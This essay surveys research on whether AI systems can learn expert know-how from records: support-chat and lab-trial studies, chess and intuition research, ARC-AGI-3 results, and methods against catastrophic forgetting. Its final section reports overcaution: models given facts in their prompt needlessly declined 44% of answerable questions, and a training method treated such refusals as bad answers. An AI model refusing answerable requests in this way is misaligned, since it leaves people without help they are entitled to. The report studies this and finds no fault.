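A record of a tutor's reply doesn't show whether the reply worked. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, studied a tool that had learned from records that included outcomes. The data cover 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. A supplier had fine-tuned a GPT model on the company's past chats, which were labelled with how long each chat took, whether the agent solved the problem, and whether the company rated that agent a top performer. During live chats, the tool suggested replies, which agents could use or ignore, and linked to technical documents.

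Agents got the tool at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because the supplier could train only a few at once and the company had a limited budget. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's results with the change among agents who did not yet have the tool. Managers decided who went first, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. An earlier pilot, in which the company chose the 22 users at random, gave similar results.

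With the tool, agents solved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%. The most skilled fifth solved no more an hour than before, and the share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction both fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it.

During outages, when the software suggested nothing, agents who had been using it still did better than before they had it. The improvement was larger for those who had used it longer and had followed its suggestions more closely. The agents had apparently learned from the suggestions rather than just copying them.

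The researchers interpret these results as the spread of top workers' practices. The tool had learned from the best agents' chats, and the agents with the most to learn from them gained the most. The best agents gained little, as one would expect if the tool was suggesting what they already did. Weaker agents also changed their wording more than stronger ones, and the two groups' chats became more alike. For example, strong agents often ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, and the tool could learn this without anyone writing it down as a rule.

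If this reading is right, know-how passed from one group of people to another through a record of what the first group did. But the tool combined the company's chats with GPT's general training and the links to documents, and any of these could help a beginner. For instance, the tool improved the agents' English, which a general model could have done without seeing the company's chats. The gains were largest on relatively rare problems, which fits the idea that the tool pooled the experience of thousands of agents, but a link to the right document would also help most on those problems. To separate these causes, the company would have had to give some agents a version of the tool that had not learned from its chats.

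A randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, had similar results, with one important difference. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report on 5,940 support agents with less than a year in the job. About half got an AI assistant, trained on past chats, that suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each conversation. Over four weeks in early 2024, access to the assistant raised customers' ratings by an average of 0.04 points on a five-point scale, but customers were just as likely as before to come back within three days with the same problem.

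Ni and colleagues explain that the assistant gave agents no new powers, so Alibaba's rules still determined which solutions they could offer. If this plausible explanation is right, the experiment could show little about whether the records conveyed better judgement of a customer's problem. The American study is not much stronger on this point. Its agents solved more problems an hour mainly because they handled more chats, and the rise of 1.3 percentage points in the share they solved was not significant. Like the tutoring experiment, both studies give stronger evidence of gains in speed or manner than of gains in judgement.

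At Alibaba the lowest-rated fifth of agents gained 0.81 points and the highest-rated fifth lost 0.28. Some of this contrast could come from agents returning to their usual level after an unusually bad or good month, though the control group should limit that. Ni and colleagues found signs that interruptions caused the top group's loss. These agents handle several chats at once, and when top agents used the assistant they spent longer away in other chats and answered more slowly later on. If so, the loss isn't evidence that the records missed whatever made these agents good. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also suggest that the top agents in their study may have accepted a quick suggestion instead of composing a better reply. In that case the tool had learned something short of the best practice in its own data.

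### Skills of the hand

Support agents and online tutors work by typing, so a chat log contains nearly everything the other person can see them do. Manual work usually leaves no comparable record. The best evidence on whether language models can help people learn manual work is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

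In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks in a biology laboratory. Their only instruction was safety training and an introduction to language models. Seventy-seven of them could use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed a core sequence of three tasks, which was the study's main measure. The difference was not significant. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

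So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimate that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also tended to get further through the steps of each task. The result is compatible with a modest benefit, but it counts against the large rise in success, from about 19% to 40%, that the trial's planners had allowed for. The trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more.

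The trial is also limited as evidence that records cannot hold manual skill, because the models advised people mainly in words and nobody had trained them on recordings of experts' hands doing these tasks. The participants' liking for videos suggests that seeing a skill done conveys something that a description leaves out, although their preference does not measure what they learned. Some of the models' failures were also unrelated to manual skill, since they often got the facts wrong in one task. In another task, which people usually learn from a mentor, 55% of those with only the internet succeeded, so people can evidently learn at least some manual know-how from public material and practice.

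The evidence is strongest where the record is most complete. The tutoring data contained words, from which the model drew guidance that made novices' replies kinder. The support chats contained both words and outcomes, so the tool could learn which habits went with success. In the laboratory trial, the models could not supply the hand movements. We would expect this pattern if machines can recover know-how wherever the record captures it, but the studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

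These studies also tested more than what a machine can learn, because most of their results depend on the machine explaining its knowledge to a person. A network could learn a skill from recordings and be no better than the loan clerk at explaining it. For general AI, whether the machine can do the work itself matters more.

### Trials that could decide the question

For social skills, a firm could test four versions of one model. The first would get no records, the second the chats of average agents, the third the chats of the best agents, and the fourth the best agents' own account of their work. A skilled interviewer would draw out that account, and an editor would match its form and length to guidance the model had drawn from the chats. The firm would then assign customers to the versions at random and let each version work on its own, with staff ready to step in. It would measure whether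 problems stayed solved and whether customers stayed with the firm.

If the version with the best agents' chats beat all the others, those chats would hold something useful that the agents had not managed to say. If it did no better than the version with average agents' chats, the model would probably have learned the firm's general routine and little of what makes someone good at the job. A trial with tutors could work the same way, with the children tested a week later on a similar problem, without help.

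A trial of manual skill needs a task with a clear measure of success. Hanging a sapphire crystal so that it vibrates for as long as possible would be suitable, because researchers can score each attempt by the crystal's quality factor. They would film practised experimenters and record the movement and force of their hands. One group of beginners would learn from these recordings, another from the best written instructions, and a third from an expert in person, all with the same hours of practice. A robot trained on the recordings would also attempt the task.

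If the robot or the first group did as well as the expert's pupils, the recordings would have contained what the expert passes on. If the pupils did better, the reason might be that the expert corrected their mistakes, not that the recordings lacked something. To check this, another group could watch the expert work in person without receiving any comments.

A success in either trial would show that records can hold what is needed for that skill, but a failure would not show that they can't. A better sensor might capture what the first one missed, such as how an experimenter judges the band of grease on the crystal, and a better model might extract something from the same recordings that an earlier one did not. The case that some know-how can't be recovered from records would be much stronger if results stopped improving while the recordings and models kept getting better.

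## Whether machine intuition holds in unfamiliar situations

Recordings of experts cover only the situations that arose during recording. A machine that learned from these recordings might judge similar situations as quickly and as well as the experts, but judge unfamiliar ones badly. Human intuition has the same weakness, which psychologists first measured in chess players.

### What chess masters see

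The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters consider no more moves than weaker players, but better ones. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tried to explain this by studying what masters see on the board. A master, a good amateur and a beginner looked at positions from the middle of real games, for five seconds each, and tried to rebuild them from memory. The master put about 16 of roughly 25 pieces on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

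Chase and Simon concluded that the master remembered familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. Masters, like everyone else, can hold only about five items in short-term memory, but for a master one item can be a group of four or five pieces. The players set pieces down in quick bursts separated by pauses of two seconds or more, and the researchers took each burst to be one chunk. They estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to learn. This kind of memory is little help with a random board, which contains hardly any familiar groups.

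Stronger players keep a small advantage on random boards, so it was an exaggeration to say they lose it completely. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, gathered 13 experiments that used random boards. In 12 of them the strongest players remembered more than the weakest. The exception was the 1973 study, which had only three players. In the Elo system used to rate chess players, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Players with a lead of 400 points remembered about five more pieces on a real board but only one more on a random board.

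A random board still contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and a master knows more patterns to recognise. Gobet and Simon reproduced the master's memory advantage on random boards with a computer simulation that stored chunks. The advantage also appears outside chess. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined 28 samples from games, music, programming, sport and other fields. The correlation between expertise and memory for scrambled material was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for weak results that researchers may not have published. This is hard to explain with theories like the Dreyfuses', in which experts take in a situation as a whole, because the pieces on a scrambled board don't form a coherent whole.

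So experts keep some of their advantage in an unfamiliar situation, to the extent that parts of it are familiar. The evidence is indirect, though, because the players only had to remember the random boards, not choose moves on them.

### When an intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein give two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

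Fire commanders meet both conditions. A burning building usually shows some sign before it collapses, and the commander soon finds out whether he read the signs correctly. Klein and two colleagues found that most commanders thought of only one option, imagined how it would work out, and went ahead if they saw no problem. The researchers had expected them to compare two. Stock pickers fail the first condition. If public information could predict a share's price, traders would already have acted on it and the price would have moved. Experience can make a stock picker more confident without making him more accurate, and Kahneman and Klein warn that people cannot tell a skilled intuition from a lucky guess by how sure they feel.

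One job can require both kinds of judgement. Auditors, for example, may be expert at checking what customers owe and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. The bookkeeper at the building-supplies firm is probably in the same position. She finds out within weeks whether she was right that a customer would pay late, but she may never find out that an invoice she approved was false.

A fire commander's intuition can also fail in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding, because he has never seen such a fire. For Kahneman and Klein, expertise includes noticing when a case fits no familiar pattern. A good doctor who notices this stops relying on her first impression and searches for the diagnosis deliberately.

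The first condition applies equally to a trained network, since training can't find a cue that isn't there. Where the cues are real but weak, a program often does better than people because it uses them the same way every time. In a 1970 study by Goldberg, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements, and on new cases the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. This is good evidence that a network trained on the loan clerk's decisions could outdo her.

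Networks have an advantage on the second condition wherever a computer can simulate the task and grade the result, because they can practise far more than any person. Elsewhere they depend on records that include outcomes. A network may also fail to detect that a case is unfamiliar. The loan network scores any file, however strange, and the score does not show that the file is unlike those the network learned from.

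### Go without looking ahead

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that plays the board game Go, separates machine intuition from calculation unusually clearly. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a neural network that takes in the board position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates which player will win. A search procedure then uses these numbers to explore the most promising continuations before the program moves.

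The program began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself, completing 29 million games over about 40 days. The search usually found a better move than the network's first choice, so training adjusted the network to predict the search's choice as well as the winner. The improved network then made later searches stronger. Over time, the network learned to pick moves immediately that had previously required a search. Chase and Simon thought practice did something similar for chess players, by turning slow conscious reasoning into fast perception.

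Silver and colleagues also tested the network without search, having it always play the move it rated most probable. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055. AlphaGo Fan, the earlier version that beat the European champion in 2015, was rated 3,144 with search. The network should therefore win more than a third of its games against AlphaGo Fan without looking ahead. Search still added a great deal. With it, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185, more than 2,000 points higher, so the network alone would lose almost every game to the full program.

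Almost every game of Go reaches positions that nobody has played before, and the network handled them. But the rules never change and every game has a definite winner, so Go meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions about as well as any task could. A game whose rules the machine did not know would be a harder test.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of such games. The player sees a coloured grid of 64 by 64 squares and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. Each game has several levels, which add new mechanics and combine the existing ones in harder ways. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 games are public, the organisers keep 55 for their own evaluations, and another 55 are for competitions.

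*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the score depends on how many actions the player needs, both to explore and to carry out a plan. If a person typically finishes a level in $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A model that needs twice as many actions as a person to finish a level scores 25%, and one that fails to finish scores zero. Later levels count for more, and the score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%. The figure for people comes from tests on about 500 members of the public, who between them could solve every game.

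The best model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the organisers' own 55 games with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This harness treats all developers' models alike and carries forward only the notes that a model saves. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

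Only the first figure is comparable with other models' scores on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of its own, instead compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness. The second figure shows what Astra can do with the memory features its developer built for it. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from similar features. Much of the difficulty on the standard harness therefore seems to lie in keeping track of what the model has already worked out.

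Some of the early difficulty may also have been visual. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five of the public games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model older than Astra, cleared every level of them. The text versions do not reproduce the games' logic exactly, because some of it is spatial, so they may have been easier.

Astra's scores are strong evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar game from little experience. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after machines could finish the games. The organisation does not claim that Astra is general AI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. The games were also less unfamiliar in September than in March, because developers had had the public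 ones for six months and could have trained models on similar games.

### Intuition or reasoning

The score counts only actions, so a model can write pages of analysis before each move without lowering its score. A high score therefore does not show that the model found the right moves by intuition.

Astra's notes suggest that it mostly reasoned. ARC Prize describes them as a compact, algebra-like shorthand for where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. In another setup that let it run code, Astra wrote programs to search for routes through a maze and predict how guards would move. All of this is explicit knowledge. In the Dreyfuses' terms, Astra worked from rules, as a novice does, but with exceptional speed and care.

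ARC Prize also ran Astra at different levels of reasoning effort, including none. The table gives each run's score and its cost to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,000) | 98.4% ($18,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |
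| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The model may have reasoned its way to the 96.7% in the bottom row, because the standard harness still let it keep notes, and it can work out a plan step by step in a note as well as in hidden reasoning. It is therefore unsafe to compare this run to AlphaGo Zero with its search switched off, or to treat the score as a remarkable result for intuition. The run without reasoning also cost nearly twice as much as the run with the most reasoning, which would be surprising if the model were only making quick judgments. Astra also did better with no reasoning than with a little, so the setting evidently does not vary the amount of thinking in a simple way.

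For many jobs, it would not matter whether a machine used intuition or reasoning, as long as it got the right answer. The difference matters when time is short, as in a fire, or when there are too many cases to afford reasoning about each one. At maximum effort on the standard harness, Astra's run cost about $475 per game. The people who took the test received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

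### Research questions with no quick answer

In ARC-AGI-3 every action has an immediately visible result, but in research months may pass before anyone knows whether an idea was worth pursuing. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, so that the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data no longer resemble the data it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a supply of computing power to answer each question and write a paper. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

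The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with plausible hypotheses, similar to those the authors had started with, but abandoned good ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which one of the authors called "a huge leap". Both agents spent less than half of their money for model use.

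The agents' own reviews of their papers are the most relevant evidence about judgement. In these reviews, the agents rejected every draft and found many of the faults the authors later found. But they listed the fatal faults alongside minor ones, and responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. An experienced researcher would probably have seen at once which criticism was fatal. The agents had days to reason about it and still did not act on it, so in this case reasoning did not make up for whatever they lacked. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call the problem poor judgement, a lack of creativity or a failure to abandon an early conclusion.

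The study was small, and its graders knew that a machine had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the first harness is less likely to have caused them.

Machines did well where feedback was quick and badly where it was slow, as Kahneman and Klein's second condition would suggest, but these results come from different models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed at the research question, had also done badly at ARC-AGI-3 on the standard harness. Nobody can separate the effect of slow feedback from the effect of a weaker model until Astra attempts the research questions.

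Researchers' intuitions may not be a reliable standard either. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which a leading AI conference had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Kirgis and colleagues didn't consider either of the agents' papers borderline, but judging which of several respectable ideas will work is harder.

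### Tests that would separate the two

A fair test of intuition would limit what the model can do before it answers. Researchers could let a model practice a new game for an unlimited time, then show it unseen positions from that game and require it to output only a move, with no notes or hidden reasoning. They would compare these moves with the ones it chose after reasoning, and repeat the test with chess, which was in its training data. People could take the same test with five seconds per position.

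If the model's immediate moves were good in chess but no better than chance in the new game, its intuition would be limited to what was in its training data, and its success in new games would come from reasoning. If the immediate moves improved as it played, it would be developing intuition through in-context learning. The comparison could not fully separate intuition from reasoning, because a large network does a lot of calculation even to produce one move.

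A test of intuition about research could use pairs of proposed experiments whose results a laboratory has obtained but not published. The model would judge which experiment had worked, once immediately and once after long reasoning, and researchers outside the laboratory would judge the same pairs. If the researchers beat chance and the model did not, the model would lack a skill that people have. If neither beat chance, picking successful experiments would be more a matter of luck, like picking stocks, and it would be unreasonable to demand it of general AI.

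## Whether a network's weights can be updated without erasing what it knows

A model that developed good judgement while practising a new game would lose it at the end of the session unless further training stored that judgement in its weights. But the same weights hold everything else the model knows, so changing them to improve at one task can make the model worse at others.

### How new learning erases old

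The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989. They taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right. Then they began teaching it the 17 sums that involve adding two. After one round of this training, it could no longer answer the old sums properly. Even its answers to 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets, got worse at first. Children don't forget how to add one when they learn to add two. Researchers now call this effect in networks catastrophic forgetting.

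A model with only two weights is enough to show how it happens. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ start at 1 and 0. Task A needs $w_1 = 1$, so the model already does it perfectly. Task B needs $w_1 + w_2 = 3$, and training measures how far the model is from doing it:

$$L_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 3)^2$$

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces this error fastest. Raising either weight helps equally, so both rise by the same amount. With a step size of 0.25, they go from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5), then to (1.75, 0.75), and converge to (2, 1). The model can now do B but has lost A, because $w_1$ is 2. The weights (1, 2) would solve both tasks, but B's error is equally low at (2, 1), so training on B alone doesn't favour the solution that preserves A.

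One remedy is replay, which mixes examples of A into the training on B. The model then reduces both errors together:

$$L_A + L_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 3)^2$$

Only (1, 2) brings this sum to zero. With the same step size, $w_1$ climbs to about 1.6 before the growing error on A pulls it back towards 1, while $w_2$ continues to 2. Replay works well in large networks too, but Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, object that a model has to rehearse more and more as its experience grows. Modern language models are also trained in several rounds with different aims, which makes it hard to choose examples that preserve the results of every round.

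Another remedy does without the old examples. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalises changes to the weights that earlier tasks rely on:

$$L = L_B + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^{A})^2$$

Here $w_i^{A}$ is the value of weight $i$ after training on A, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $F_i$, the Fisher information, measures how sharply the model's predictions on A change when weight $i$ changes. In the example, A depends only on $w_1$, so $F_1 = 1$ and $F_2 = 0$. The penalty reduces to $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1 - 1)^2$, and training again ends at (1, 2). With $\lambda = 1$, a penalty that protected both weights equally would leave them at about (1.67, 0.67), which solves neither task.

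Both remedies are appropriate only if the old task is still worth protecting. Suppose the world changes so that A now needs $w_1 = 2$. If the model trains on the new version of A with the old penalty and $\lambda = 1$, $w_1$ stops at 1.5, halfway between the outdated value and the right one. Replaying old examples of A has the same effect. So a learner also needs a way to tell whether new information adds to what it knows or replaces it.

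### A fast memory and a slow one

People learn new things every day without losing most of what they knew. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed the theory of complementary learning systems in 1995 to explain this. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobes, stores particular experiences quickly. The cortex learns slowly and picks up what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus then replays recent experiences to the cortex, often during sleep, so that the cortex takes in each one gradually, mixed with others.

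McClelland and colleagues used a network that knew some facts about animals and plants. When they trained it only on penguins, which are birds that swim but cannot fly, the training damaged what it knew about other animals. When they mixed penguins in with the other examples, the network learned about them more slowly but with little damage. On this theory, the brain needs two memory stores because a single one could not learn quickly without damaging what it already knew.

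HM's amnesia fits the theory, since his surgeons had removed much of his hippocampus and he kept most of his older knowledge. His improvement at mirror drawing suggests that some skills reach long-term memory by another route.

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares language models to patients with this kind of amnesia, because nothing passes from a model's fast store, the context window, into its weights. Notes kept in the harness make the fast store last longer, but they don't transfer anything into the weights.

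### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also lose its plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which required it to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. The network kept most of its weights from one task to the next. Its accuracy was about 89% on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, roughly the same as that of a network with no hidden layers.

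Dohare and colleagues tested the network only on the task it had just practised, so forgetting cannot explain the decline. Over time, many of its units had stopped contributing anything useful. The researchers largely prevented the loss by continually resetting a very small share of the least useful units to new random values. The networks were small and learned from scratch, so we cannot tell from this result how soon a large language model would have the same problem. But it does show that a method can pass a short test of forgetting and still fail over a longer period.

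### Writing to a small part of the network

Most recent methods try to limit how much of the network each lesson affects. Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, replaced one layer of a language model with a memory of a million slots, of which each token uses only a tiny fraction. When new material arrives, training changes only the slots that are specific to it. Each slot $i$ gets a score:

$$\text{score}_i = p_i \cdot \log\frac{N + 1}{n_i + 1}$$

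Here $p_i$ is slot $i$'s share of all the lookups that the new material causes, $N$ is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and $n_i$ is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that every batch uses probably helps with something general, such as grammar, and it scores close to zero. Search engines use the same kind of score to find a document's distinctive words.

The model had 1.3 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another. Updating 500 slots at a time was enough to learn the facts, and the model's score on a separate set of general questions fell by 11%. That score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and by 71% with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The choice of slots mattered, because forgetting returned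 when training changed every slot that the new material touched.

The method would be more useful if developers could apply it to models they already have. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to pretrained models and also reports quick learning with little forgetting. Both studies mainly test whether a model can recall facts, which is very different from learning to word a reminder tactfully.

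*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the original model's weights unchanged. A second network takes a document and, in under a second, produces a set of added weights called an adapter. With the adapter attached, the model should answer questions as if the document were in its context window. The second network was trained on many documents to reduce the difference between the model's answers with the document in context and its answers with only the adapter.

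On a standard reading test, Google's Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, answered without the passage in front of it and reached 82.5% of the score it gets with the passage. In another test, it could recall a number hidden in a text of up to 40,000 tokens, five times the length of its context window. The method stores what the model learns in an adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged, so it cannot cause permanent forgetting, because detaching the adapter restores the old model. But adapters grow with the length of the text, and years of a firm's documents would produce many of them. Something would have to merge them or choose the right one for each request, and a store of written notes has the same difficulty with choosing.

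### Learning from the model's own attempts

Forgetting also depends on where the training examples come from. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers that somebody else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods on a 3-billion-weight language model learning to do mathematics, answer chemistry questions and use software tools, and on a 7-billion-weight robot model learning to pick up a can. When both methods had taught the new task equally well, reinforcement learning had done much less damage to older abilities.

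They explain this by how far training moves the model from its earlier behaviour. They measure the distance on the new task:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is a request, $y$ is a possible answer, and $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities the old and new models give to that answer. $D$ is zero if the two models behave identically. Suppose the firm's owner supplies 200 of her own payment reminders. Supervised fine-tuning would teach the model her exact phrases, including those that make no difference to whether customers pay. Reinforcement learning would start from reminders the model already tends to write and favour the ones that got customers to pay, so the model would change less.

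The researchers tested this explanation in a small experiment with handwritten digits. The network had to indicate whether a digit was odd or even, and for an even digit any even number counted as correct. Supervised training taught it one arbitrary set of correct labels, while reinforcement learning accepted any correct label. A curve based on $D$ accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods. When the researchers worked out which correct labels were closest to the network's existing behaviour and used them for supervised training, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore seems to come from the smaller change in behaviour rather than from the use of rewards.

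In the language models, the curve accounted for 71% of the variation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) tested the same relationship on different tasks and found a correlation of only 0.52, with some models drifting further but forgetting less. Distance from the old behaviour is therefore a useful but imperfect predictor of forgetting. Distance between the old and new weights is a worse one. In the two-weight example, (2, 1) is closer to the starting point than (1, 2), but it is the solution that spoils A.

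Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each answer, which much office work lacks. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gets a similar benefit from an expert's examples alone. One copy of the model, the teacher, is given a question and the expert's answer, while another copy, the student, is given only the question. The student writes its own answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. In effect, training moves what the model learns in context into its weights, much like the loop that critics of the imitation argument proposed.

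A Qwen model with 7 billion weights learned three skills in turn this way (chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning) and kept each one while learning the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill faded once the model began training on another. The method also worked for new facts. The researchers trained the model on articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its original training, then asked it direct and indirect questions about them. An indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

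| How the model got the facts | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval that always supplied the right article | 91% | 100% |
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |

Self-distillation took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and still caused some forgetting. Its success also depends on how well the model learns in context. On the chemistry questions, a 3-billion-weight model was a poor teacher and scored lower with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, while a 7-billion-weight model scored 4 points higher and a 14-billion-weight model 7 points higher. Self-distillation also works poorly when a model must learn a very different way of responding, such as reasoning step by step instead of answering at once.

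### Parts that learn at different speeds

Researchers at Google have tried to build something like the brain's fast and slow stores into the network. Nested Learning adds blocks of weights that update while the model is in use, but less often than the context window, which changes with every token. The other weights stay fixed. For example, one block might change every thousand tokens and the next every ten thousand, so the slower block keeps traces of what the faster one has since overwritten.

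The online essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that the largest model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights, and that another experiment added the new blocks to a Llama model with 8 billion. The models were taught two languages that were absent from their training data, first Manchu and then Kalamang. With ordinary in-context learning, they forgot the first language when they learned the second. A version with three update speeds did almost as well on both languages as models that had been taught only one.

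Behrouz and colleagues, whose team designed Nested Learning, think this only postpones forgetting because the new knowledge still competes for the same weights. They propose a sleep phase, which Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented to a wider audience in October 2026. Before a fast block overwrites its contents, the model switches on some unused weights in a slower block and trains only those, so that it keeps the abilities it had before the overwrite. In a second stage, called dreaming, the model writes its own training material about recent experience. It tests the material by training copies of itself on it, and learns to write more of the kind that helped.

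The experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion weights. In one, a model answered questions about a passage without being able to see it. It got 31.9% right before studying the passage and 48.9% afterwards, or 46.2% when it had studied 200 passages. An earlier method, in which models write their own study material, scored 46.7% after one passage and 43.2% after 200. The system scored only about 36% without dreaming, so on this test most of the benefit came from the study material and much less from moving memories between blocks.

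The sleep phase improved retention more. In the test with two new languages, the model forgot less with more stages of consolidation, and with three stages it kept nearly everything. Behrouz and colleagues suggest building in the spare weights from the start and switching them on as the model needs them. A system that slept every night for years would need many spare weights or a way to merge old ones, and a test with three stages cannot show how well that would work.

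### News from an invented future

*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses invented events to test whether a model has learned new facts, since the model may already have read about real ones. The test, ParallelEvents, has 41 sets of linked events dated between 2030 and 2035, such as a World Cup and a typhoon that causes floods. In the paper's training method, Synapse, a larger model writes news articles about these events, along with questions and good and bad answers. The bad answers include outdated facts, inventions and needless refusals, and the model being trained learns to prefer the good ones.

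The table compares the results after the researchers inserted 542 facts with those of the strongest methods that put the facts in the prompt. The last two columns give scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Facts in the prompt | Synapse | MMLU-Pro before | MMLU-Pro after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 63.3% | 73.7% | 44.5% | 43.8% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 57.7% | 64.9% | 40.9% | 37.4% |
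| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 53.7% | 79.1% | 38.9% | 36.5% |

Synapse's advantage was largest on questions about an event's consequences, such as its effect on tourism or trade. Models given the facts in the prompt declined to answer 44% of these, so some of Synapse's advantage came from its greater willingness to answer, which the training had encouraged. Putting the facts in the prompt worked better for direct questions about single facts, mostly because Synapse got exact numbers wrong, such as a typhoon's wind speed. Adding ten retrieved facts to the trained model's prompt closed that gap and gave the best results overall.

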